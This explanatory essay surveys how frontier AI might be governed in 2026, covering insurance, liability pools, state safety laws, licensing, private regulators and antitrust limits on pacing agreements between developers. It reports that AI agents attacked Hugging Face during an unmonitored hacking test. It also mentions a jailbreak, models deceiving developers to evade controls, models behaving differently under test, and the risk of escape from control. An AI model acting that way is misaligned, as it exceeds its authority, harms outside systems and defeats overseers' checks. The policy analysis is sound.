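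Insurers have so far treated AI warily. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley had drafted broader exclusions for some of its policies. But in 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began to cover companies for losses caused by chatbot mistakes. The Financial Times reported that year that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. Insurers seem fairly willing to sell limited cover for everyday errors, which they can count and price, but reluctant to take on losses that could hit many clients at once.

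Compulsory insurance alone would not solve the $5 trillion problem. Adding a $100 billion policy to the developer's own $500 billion would put $600 billion at stake, raising the amount worth spending on prevention from $0.5 billion to $0.6 billion. Justifying the $2 billion precaution would require $1.5 trillion of cover, well above the combined capital of the world's reinsurers (the companies that insure other insurers). Insurers would also have to price the risk of a disaster that has never happened, and could underprice it as badly as banks underpriced their own risks before 2008.

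The best argument for compulsory insurance is probably that it pays for inspection. An insurer with $100 billion at stake could demand to see internal tests that customers never hear about. It could have required OpenAI to use monitors in its hacking tests, which would have cost little because OpenAI already used them elsewhere. Insurance is less likely to make a developer accept a long, expensive delay to a release.

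### The nuclear model

The United States already requires insurance against one rare and potentially ruinous risk, a nuclear accident. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of a large reactor has to buy private insurance, currently $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all such reactors share the excess, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. The two layers total about $16 billion, and the companies are not liable beyond that.

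This arrangement gives each owner a financial stake in how the others behave. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear companies set up an institute that inspects one another's plants. Suppose five AI developers formed a similar pool, and each promised $50 billion towards a disaster at any of them. If one developer ran a 0.1% risk of disaster, each of the other four would have an expected loss of $50 million. They might well spend some of that on inspecting the careless developer, but they would be unlikely to pay it $2 billion to take a precaution.

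The cap protects companies from the largest losses, which matter most here. Kierans and colleagues support the model as a way to reward developers that meet safety standards, but acknowledge that a limit on liability doesn't limit the harm. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima disaster would cost nearly $200 billion, about twelve times what the American pool could pay. The pool also spreads costs across around 90 reactors, while frontier AI has only a handful of developers to share them. American reactors need a federal licence, so their safety record doesn't show what pooled liability would achieve without licensing.

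### How quickly liability acts

Meta's settlement over social media gives some idea of how long a large case can take. American states sued in 2023, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model, and settled in August 2026, about a week before GPT-6 Astra came out. The evidence predated the lawsuit. Arturo Béjar, an engineer who last worked for Meta in 2021, testified that internal research showed young users having harmful experiences far more often than the company disclosed, according to The National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* (2026).

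Outlook India's *Meta Agrees To Landmark $18 Billion Settlement With US States* (2026) reports that Meta will pay $12.7 billion over ten years, and another $5.3 billion if rival platforms reach comparable agreements. The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) puts the company's 2025 revenue at $201 billion, so even the full sum averages less than 1% of that revenue a year. Florida's attorney general called the payments "peanuts" and refused to join the settlement.

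The money in Meta's settlement may matter less than the changes to its product. Teenagers will get a default limit of two hours a day that only a parent can lift, and an independent auditor will check Meta's work. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that the limit will drop to one hour if YouTube, TikTok and Snap agree to similar steps. Even under threat of a jury verdict, Meta made its strictest limits depend on what its rivals did.

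Liability can also change a company's behavior long before any judgment, because the company may respond to the publicity or to the prospect of many similar suits. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve, Bloomberg Government reported. It later stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18, though it relaxed some other mental health restrictions a month afterwards, according to Thubron. But both examples concern harm that had already happened to identifiable people. A threatened lawsuit can prompt a company to fix a chatbot within weeks, but the damage from a catastrophe may be impossible to repair.

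### Ball's objection and Khan's case for existing law

Dean Ball objects that strict liability encourages care only where care can reduce the risk. This objection is strongest for AI agents that fail in ways nobody could have predicted, because the only way a developer could avoid paying for those failures would be to release fewer agents.

Economists who favour strict liability would reply that this is one of its advantages. Trout distinguishes how carefully a company does something from how much of it the company does, and a firm that pays for all the harm it causes has a reason to do less of whatever can't be made safe. This is a good reply if the developer's revenue roughly matches the good its agents do. Where patients or pupils get large benefits that the developer can't charge for, Ball is right that strict liability could stop a useful product. His objection is weak against liability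 for something like the July attack, since OpenAI knew of a precaution that would probably have helped. Ball's own proposal, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), would protect developers from lawsuits over other people's misuse if a licensed private body certified their safety. That would make the rules more predictable, but victims' protection would depend heavily on how strict the certifier was.

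Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to 2025, thinks governments should begin with the laws they already have. She argues that product liability, negligence and consumer protection law all apply to AI companies, and that prosecutors can pursue executives personally for crimes. She wants officials to enforce these laws immediately over the attack on Hugging Face and similar breaches. Jensen Huang says no new laws are needed, but Khan doesn't think the existing ones are sufficient. She wants Congress to consider compulsory tests, independent supervision and breaking up the largest AI companies.

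State attorneys general have started to do part of what she asks. On 14 October 2026, eight of them sued OpenAI, mainly over what they call unfounded claims that its products were safe, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). A deception claim can succeed even if a court decides that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product. But laws against misleading customers are poorly suited to protecting people who were never customers, and a company might comply by making weaker safety claims.

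Iowa's complaint goes further, with a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. If that count succeeds, a court will have applied existing law to conduct inside a developer that no customer could see. Florida has requested a ban on new OpenAI models without outside safety checks. If granted, the ban would amount to a requirement for approval before release, imposed by a single state court on a company whose models people use worldwide.

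## Public rules that apply before harm occurs

A judge would impose the ban that Florida wants after harm had occurred, and it would bind only one company. Legislatures can write rules in advance that apply to every developer. The mildest rules require a company to publish its safety plans, and the strictest require it to get permission before going ahead. By December 2026, three American states had passed milder rules, while Congress was still debating stricter ones.

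### Published plans and incident reports

California's law on frontier developers, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. To meet the definition, the incident must involve a model helping to make a weapon such as a pathogen, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime on its own, or escaping human control.

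Each developer chooses the tests and danger thresholds in its plan. It may weaken the plan at any time, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would allow revisions as frequent as Anthropic's. But a developer now breaks the law if it ignores its published plan or makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Employees who work on these risks can report dangers to officials, and the company may not punish them for it.

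Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic takes in every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties.

New York's law is similar but somewhat stricter. The governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shortens the usual reporting deadline to 72 hours and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to run the scheme, and developers pay for it.

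The duty to report incidents is narrow in both states. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone or does catastrophic damage. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a hacking test and injured nobody, so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the company had nothing to report. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would close much of this gap by classifying any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

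### Independent audits

A published plan is of limited use if nobody checks whether the company follows it. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the act that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026 as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers. According to Latham & Watkins, the law takes effect in January 2027, the audits begin in 2028, and the penalties are the same as in New York.

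The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, bars an auditor and the developer it audits from holding a financial interest in each other. The developer pays the auditor but can't make the payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

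These auditors check whether a company has met the law's requirements, including that it follow its own plan. They don't decide whether its models are safe. An auditor at OpenAI in June 2026 could have objected to the missing monitors on its hacking tests if the company had promised them in its plan, but without that promise the company might have passed.

### Tests and the power to block a release

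In June 2026 Amodei argued that the risks had become clear enough for governments to go beyond transparency. He proposed a system based on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which qualified outsiders would test powerful models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if it judged these risks unacceptable. Amodei would limit this power to those four areas and add protections against political favouritism.

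According to Anthropic (2026), the proposal would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Amodei would tie penalties to a company's worldwide revenue and raise them for repeat violations. A fine of 1% on revenue of $50 billion would be $500 million, too large to treat as a minor business expense.

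Under federal policy, developers still choose whether to give the government early access to their models. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that President Trump's executive order of 2 June invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before they share it with other trusted partners, but explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing. The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced in November, would make a review by the National Security Agency compulsory. The agency would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, and a developer would generally have to adopt its recommendations before release. If the agency missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

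That deadline protects companies from endless delay, but it would also lead an understaffed agency to approve models by default. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes the same criticism of a proposed framework in which a federal testing centre must evaluate each model but cannot block it. The requirement would have little force unless the centre had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

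Officials also need a clear standard for what to block. In June the government objected to a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, in Anthropic's model Fable 5. Anthropic disputed how serious it was and said that the same standard "would essentially halt all new model deployments" if officials applied it to everyone. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, but users keep finding ways around every developer's safeguards, so a rule against all jailbreaks would block nearly every model. FGS Global (2026) reported in late June that the models were still offline while the two sides worked on a common way to judge jailbreaks. Under a workable standard, officials would have to judge a jailbreak by how much harm it allows and how hard it is to find.

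### Licences

If the government has only a power to block, a developer can go ahead unless officials object, whereas a licensing system makes it wait for their approval. The difference matters most when officials are slow or unsure, because only licensing holds the developer back until they decide. Amodei's proposal is milder than the aviation rules it draws on, since an airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until regulators have certified the design.

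A licence can also apply earlier, to the training of a model. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public, and it would forbid the release of superintelligence. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the bill's criteria include the abilities to speed up AI research, break into secured systems and keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. In July, OpenAI's agents had already shown that they could break into secured systems.

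### Uses, models or companies

Lawmakers also have to decide what a rule applies to. Andrew Ng would regulate uses, such as medical diagnosis or lending. Most of the laws above start from the model and the computation used to train it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for regulating the company that develops the model.

Critics expect rules on uses of AI to be both burdensome and incomplete. A 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affect decisions about jobs, loans or insurance. It defined a decision so broadly that a company might have needed the paperwork to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Yet such rules would do little about a model that learned during training to deceive people, since the company using it could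 rarely detect the problem. Weak rules on companies that deploy AI may also lead developers to do less safety work, as happens in a theoretical model by Laufer and colleagues.

Rules on models depend on identifying the dangerous ones, and the amount of computation used in training is an increasingly poor guide to which those are. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming, although its training almost certainly fell below the usual computation threshold. Models of this kind also do better when they have more time to work on a question, and a threshold based on training doesn't count the computation they use during that time. Hundreds of small models working together could be more dangerous than one large one, a concern that the attack on Hugging Face supports. A threshold based on dangerous behaviour would avoid the problem,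 but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that it would give developers a reason not to look for such behaviour.

One proposal for regulating frontier AI draws on a comparison with banking. Regulators supervise banks as companies because a bank's safety depends on what it does every day, whereas a drug stays much the same after it leaves the factory and can be approved as a product. Some AI risks likewise don't come from any one model. A company might let spies steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its security. It might also own one model that acts skilfully by itself and another that knows how to make a pathogen, and the combination could be more dangerous than either. The proposal's example threshold would cover any company that spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development.

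Spending is also only a proxy for danger. A small company could build a dangerous model on a small budget by modifying one that someone else gave away or by finding a much cheaper training method. The California Legislature acknowledges in SB 53 that smaller developers may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need another law. For now, the few companies at the frontier are easy to identify, and a high threshold exempts start-ups from the paperwork.

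California, New York and Illinois combine the two approaches by looking at both a model's computation and its developer's revenue. Revenue is probably the wrong measure of a company, because a laboratory could spend billions of investors' dollars on powerful models without selling anything. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would cover that laboratory. California would require it to report serious incidents but not to publish a safety plan, and SB 53 sets no fine if it fails to report.

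The European Union's AI Act regulates some uses of AI and sets separate rules for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, test them with simulated attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity, as the lawyer Stijn Huijts explains. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can demand that the developer withdraw a model. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

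### Models that nobody buys

The European rules are much stricter than the American ones on models for sale, but Huijts finds that they generally don't cover internal research models or tests before release. The American state laws, though much weaker, do cover a company's internal use of its own models. A large developer must explain how it handles the risks of that use and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment it makes of those risks. In California the developer can set any reasonable schedule for these summaries, while in New York the state must agree to the schedule.

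| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it requires for internal models | Can officials stop internal work as unsafe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Generally nothing | No |
| California's SB 53 | In force | A safety plan and risk summaries | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | The same, and a registration | No |
| Illinois's act | From January 2027, with audits from 2028 | The same, and a yearly audit | No |
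| American AI Security Act | Bill | Nothing until the developer plans a release | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Nothing if the system is never offered to others | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Incident reports, audits and safety assessments | Yes, if catastrophe is imminent |

The AI Kill Switch Act was prompted by an attack on Hugging Face that it would not have covered. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had carried out the attack. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defiance. But it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured tests, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

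Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a developer's training or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. This is the only measure in the table that could have stopped OpenAI's tests in July. But someone would first have had to tell the Secretary about the tests, and OpenAI itself was slow to notice the attack.

### Private regulators that compete

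Governments may struggle to hire enough people who understand frontier models. In 2019 Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed regulatory markets to address this. Under their proposal, the government sets a required result, such as a maximum rate at which agents escape from tests. It then licenses private regulators, and each developer has to hire one. The regulators compete to find the cheapest and most reliable ways to achieve the result, and the government can withdraw the licence of one that fails.

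This goes further than the audits in Illinois because the government, not the developer, sets the goal. A private regulator could also have powers an auditor lacks, such as imposing fines.

The danger is that developers will choose the most lenient regulator. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how a government could prevent this through the way it pays regulators. In the model, regulators choose between thorough and superficial inspection, and companies can see which kind they face before deciding how careful to be.

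Suppose that thorough inspection costs a regulator $10 million more than cursory inspection, and the government offers it a $50 million bounty for each unsafe company it catches. Companies that face a thorough regulator behave safely, so the regulator catches nobody, earns no bounty and loses the extra $10 million. It will do better by inspecting less thoroughly, and then companies can be careless again.

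Bova and colleagues recommend always paying the regulator unless it misses something it should have found. If the payment is $20 million, a thorough regulator keeps $10 million after its extra costs, while a superficial one keeps all $20 million if nobody notices what it missed. Thorough inspection is therefore more profitable only if the government discovers more than half of these failures. A regulatory market needs a competent government to oversee it, even if private companies do most of the regulating.

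In their model, such markets work better than direct government regulation when nobody knows how large the risks are. But the model has 50 AI companies and 50 regulators, and frontier AI has far fewer developers. A private regulator with only five possible clients might be reluctant to offend one. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with about five laboratories, a government assessor could be faster and more independent.

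A draft federal bill would license "independent verification organizations" to audit large AI developers, and a Virginia law orders a study of a similar scheme, according to DLA Piper (2026). King & Spalding reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also discussed a body like FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that supervises American stockbrokers.

### Going slowly when harm is permanent

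All of these rules take time, and delay has drawbacks. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman modeled when delay is worthwhile. In their model, a new technology makes the economy grow faster but may turn out to be dangerous, and people learn more about the danger over time. If disaster strikes, some industries that have adopted the technology can't go back to the old one. Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that society should adopt such a technology slowly at first and speed up as it gains confidence.

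An example shows why it matters whether harm is permanent. Suppose a technology would bring $100 billion a year if every industry used it, but has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that will emerge within a year. If every industry has adopted it by then, the flaw will do $2 trillion of permanent damage. Limiting adoption to a tenth of the economy for the first year gives up $90 billion in benefits but avoids an expected loss of $180 billion (10% of nine-tenths of $2 trillion), so the limit is worthwhile. If industries could quickly switch back and keep the damage to $500 billion, the limit would avoid an expected loss of only $45 billion, and everyone should adopt the technology at once.

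Acemoglu and Lensman also find that a faster-growing technology can justify slower adoption, if the damage it could do grows along with its benefits. This nearly reverses the usual argument that a very promising technology is too valuable to delay. They suggest keeping a new technology out of the industries where a failure would do the most harm until people understand it better.

The argument for delay depends on people learning something while they wait. They learn very little about a rare danger from a decade without incidents, so a delay needs to include tests and research. Because the model describes how a technology spreads among its users, it supports gradual release better than it supports limits on training, although similar reasoning applies to a laboratory that gives untested agents access to the internet.

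### What officials know, and when

Developers know far more about their models than officials do, so regulators may impose pointless burdens and overlook real dangers. Amodei accepts that this is a general problem with regulation. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology is easy to control early on, when people can't foresee its effects, and hard to control by the time they can. He thinks this made detailed rules a bad idea in 2023 and 2024, when they could have created useless paperwork and missed the main risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of o1-mini supports this view. The Kill Switch Act suggests that lawmakers can fail to address a danger even after an accident has revealed it.

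Officials' ignorance about AI is a good argument against telling engineers how to build a model, but a weak one against making companies disclose what they know, since officials learn from disclosure. Ball and Ramakrishnan think reducing uncertainty may be the chief task of regulation for now. Legislators can also plan for their own mistakes. For example, from January 2027, a California department must review SB 53's definitions every year and recommend changes.

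Testing is harder to defend against this objection because models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits, says oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. A passed test is therefore weak evidence of safety, but a failed one is much more informative, and a power to block lets officials act on it.

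### Whether developers would write the rules

Regulatory capture occurs when companies steer rules to their own advantage. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice had become law. New York's governor reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace all of it with California's text. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that much of the final law copies California's, though some original provisions survived. Fisher Phillips calls the result narrower and less punitive than the bill legislators first passed.

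None of this proves capture. The governor's stated objection was that the bill imposed broad duties without enough detail, and matching another state's law makes compliance easier. The main duties begin at $500 million in revenue, which counts against the fear that leading developers will use heavy rules to crush small competitors. The record suggests that developers have more success in keeping rules weak.

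A federal law could further weaken state AI rules. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own requirements on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has been reworking it to override only state laws that are less strict than the federal bill, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A Senate draft from September would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

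Anthropic's role also deserves some suspicion. It helped pass all three state laws, and Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for its federal proposals. A company can sincerely want a rule that also suits its business. The best protection is probably to let outsiders check the regulator's work, through published audit reports, rules against conflicts of interest and more than one source of expertise. Politicians could also abuse a power to block by punishing a company they dislike. Written standards and a right to appeal would help against both dangers.

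### Why drug approval is a poor template

Some proposals would treat a frontier model like a new medicine. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine what makes drug approval work. The regulator knows exactly which molecule it is judging and which company is responsible. Doctors know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and have good ways to measure it. Testing or selling a new drug in secret is also hard, because hospitals, insurers and funding agencies are involved.

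Frontier AI meets few of these conditions. A developer can change a model after approval, or connect it to tools that give it new abilities. Nobody has a complete list of possible harms, let alone their probabilities. A company can train and use a model without any outsider noticing. Drug approval usually takes seven or eight years, according to Amodei, but a frontier model is out of date within months.

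However, Carpenter and Ezell don't reject approval altogether. Drug regulators started without good tests and developed them alongside the science. Approval is easier when there are few companies to regulate, and frontier AI has even fewer than the drug industry. Approval also gives companies a lasting reason to behave well, since they will need the same regulator's consent for their next product. This incentive would be strong for frontier developers because they release new models so often.

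A law can create some of the missing conditions. Drug companies can't hide their trials partly because they have to register a drug before testing it on people. New York's law takes a small step in this direction. From 2027, large developers must file a statement to build or run a frontier model in the state, though it covers little more than the company's owners and contact details. With a register of large training runs and risky tests, officials would know where to look. A government could set one up long before it was ready to approve or reject models.

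### Whether rivals abroad would gain

AP reports that President Trump resists measures that could hold the industry back because he sees it as vital to global competition. Zuckerberg similarly warned against delaying American releases by even a month. If American developers wait and Chinese developers do not, the most capable models could belong to companies that American regulators cannot inspect.

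A rule can bind foreign companies as well as domestic ones. The EU's rules apply to any developer that sells in Europe, and New York's apply to models that anyone develops, deploys or operates in the state. These laws do much less to constrain a foreign developer that gives its model away online. Some safety rules also protect a country's lead. Amodei wants developers to guard their models against theft, which would make it harder for a rival to catch up by stealing one.

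How much a review slows a developer also depends on what the developer can do while waiting. Suppose a company finishes a new model every three months and each one waits 60 days for approval. Customers get each model two months late, but the company still produces four a year, and its research need not fall behind. With a limit on training, however, each delay would push back every later model.

But this answer assumes that the company can keep using the new model internally while it waits, to write code and help build the next one. A review that applies only to releases causes little delay in the race with China partly because it does not restrict this internal use. For the same reason, it would not have stopped the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

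## Agreements between competing developers to slow down

Developers could slow their internal work as well as their releases by agreeing on how fast to build. The two views of frontier AI lead to opposite conclusions about such an agreement. Suppose the five developers in the earlier example agreed to restore the three weeks of safety tests that each had cut. On the technology view, the agreement would free them from a trap created by a shared hazard, a danger from any one developer that threatens all of them and the public. But customers would also wait three weeks longer for each model, and if AI is an ordinary product, competition law is meant to stop rivals from arranging such delays.

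### Amodei's three steps

Amodei proposed such coordination in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. His two reasons were the attack on Hugging Face and recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Recursive self-improvement had sped up progress since about that summer, and he feared it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. He uses "pacing" to mean slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, provided researchers spent that time on alignment.

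His first step needs no agreement between rivals. Each frontier company would let outside evaluators, such as METR, work inside it with access much like an employee's. The evaluators would examine both the finished models and how the company trains them, and would report incidents. Some bank supervisors already work inside banks. Anthropic immediately committed to this step.

In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies considering such agreements, describes how a limit might work. A model that could break into computers at a certain success rate would have to pass particular alignment tests before its developer could train it further. Companies could also limit the computing power they use for training, or how far they let AI improve AI.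 In the third step, democratic and authoritarian governments would coordinate, with some way to verify that each side complies.

Amodei expected US antitrust (competition) law to get in the way of the second step. He wanted the government to mediate talks between the companies. It wouldn't have to take part, he wrote, but it would at least need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

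Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed variations of the plan within hours, according to the lawyer Evan Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026). Altman also promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI. But Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reported that he did not think OpenAI needed to wait for an antitrust exemption. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said the company had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

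Governments were much less keen. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and Chinese state media called the plan an attempt to hold China back. Chinese state media had some reason to think this, since Amodei's essay said he wanted to preserve America's lead. The two governments have since taken a smaller step by setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

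### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds of agreement, such as fixing prices or limiting output, are illegal "per se", meaning courts will not consider any justification for them. A court could put a joint pause in that category, as Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* some months before Amodei's essay.

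The rule of reason might not save the agreement either. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that it had banned competitive bidding because low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Court held that Congress had decided competition produces better results, so an industry could not excuse itself by arguing that competition was too dangerous. Amodei's argument is uncomfortably similar. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with frontier AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on outsiders. But American antitrust law largely assumes the product view, and judges applying the rule of reason look mainly at competition in the market concerned. They give little weight to the benefit to bystanders, which is the best reason for pacing.

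The legal risk of a pause depends partly on how developers design it. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer stops work on it and developers of similar models stop too. This carries little legal risk if each company decides for itself, because there is no agreement, but a formal contract between them would be very risky. They could instead each hire the same auditor and let it decide when to pause. Felstead considers this easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still delay another's product.

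In some of the economic models, firms can slow down together if each can quickly see what the others are doing. But inspections, notices and penalties for leaving would also help a plaintiff prove that the firms had made an illegal agreement.

Losing such a case would be expensive because private plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. Suppose an agreement reduced the value of 20 million subscriptions by $2 a month each for a year. Subscribers would lose $480 million, and the companies could owe them $1.44 billion.

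Four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay appeared. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports their allegation that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The subscribers' lawyers treat the essay as the offer and Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that he knew the legal risk. They object to companies deciding together to slow down instead of each taking responsibility for its own models, but they don't deny that AI may need to slow down.

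The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, and praising a rival's essay is weak evidence of a promise to hold back a model. Companies may also reach the same decision independently, for example after reading about the same accident. The private talks that Lehane described could be stronger evidence if anyone discussed release dates.

### What European law forbids

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and lists agreements that limit technical development as an example. Companies can defend an agreement if it improves production or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and does not eliminate competition. They can also try this defence for an agreement to limit output, but it rarely works.

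"Consumers" here means the product's buyers. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines also accept some benefits to society, as long as the buyers substantially overlap with the people who benefit. Nearly all of a frontier developer's customers would gain from avoiding a catastrophe, so an agreement to slow down may be somewhat easier to defend in Europe than in the United States. The companies would still have to show that a less restrictive measure, such as a shared test, would not be enough.

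An agreement about technology can hurt the public. In one European case, carmakers that had worked together on reducing exhaust emissions agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about $1 billion, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. AI developers who agreed to run at least a certain safety test would not be repeating the carmakers' offence unless they also agreed to run no more tests than that.

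### Agreeing on safety instead of speed

Developers take much less legal risk if they agree on safety practices but each set their own schedule. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies limited their options by talking about a slowdown when they could have talked about common safety procedures, with later releases as a side effect, Clubic reports. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, is more optimistic. He argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output, and that the law already protects restrictions that a legitimate joint project requires.

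Existing protections mostly cover this kind of joint work. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, describes three:

- The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives qualifying joint research the benefit of the rule of reason and limits plaintiffs to their actual losses. It expressly excludes agreements to restrict output.
- The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act exempts exchanges of information about cyber threats. It might cover some research on dangerous models, but its wording leaves room for doubt.
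- Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask how it would apply the law. This is slower, but it gives them an answer about their own case.

Federal agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and have since opened an inquiry into whether to replace them. Legal uncertainty may already have limited cooperation. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public. Felstead thinks this may reflect fear of regulators.

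If five developers agreed never to run a hacking test without a live monitor on the agents, they would address a fault that contributed to the July attack without directly restricting anyone's output. It would do less about Amodei's other worry, because if AI is improving itself faster than people can follow, the speed is the problem. Developers could write a safety standard strict enough to slow everyone down, but a court might then treat it as a limit on output.

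### The case that this is a cartel

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, was suspicious of companies that wanted both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. "They're asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge," he said on 15 September, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. A month earlier he had called competition between model developers "pretty ferocious" and pointed to near-weekly releases as a sign of health, Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reported. By that measure, an agreement that slowed releases would look like harm to competition. By October the administration was calling the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump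 Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

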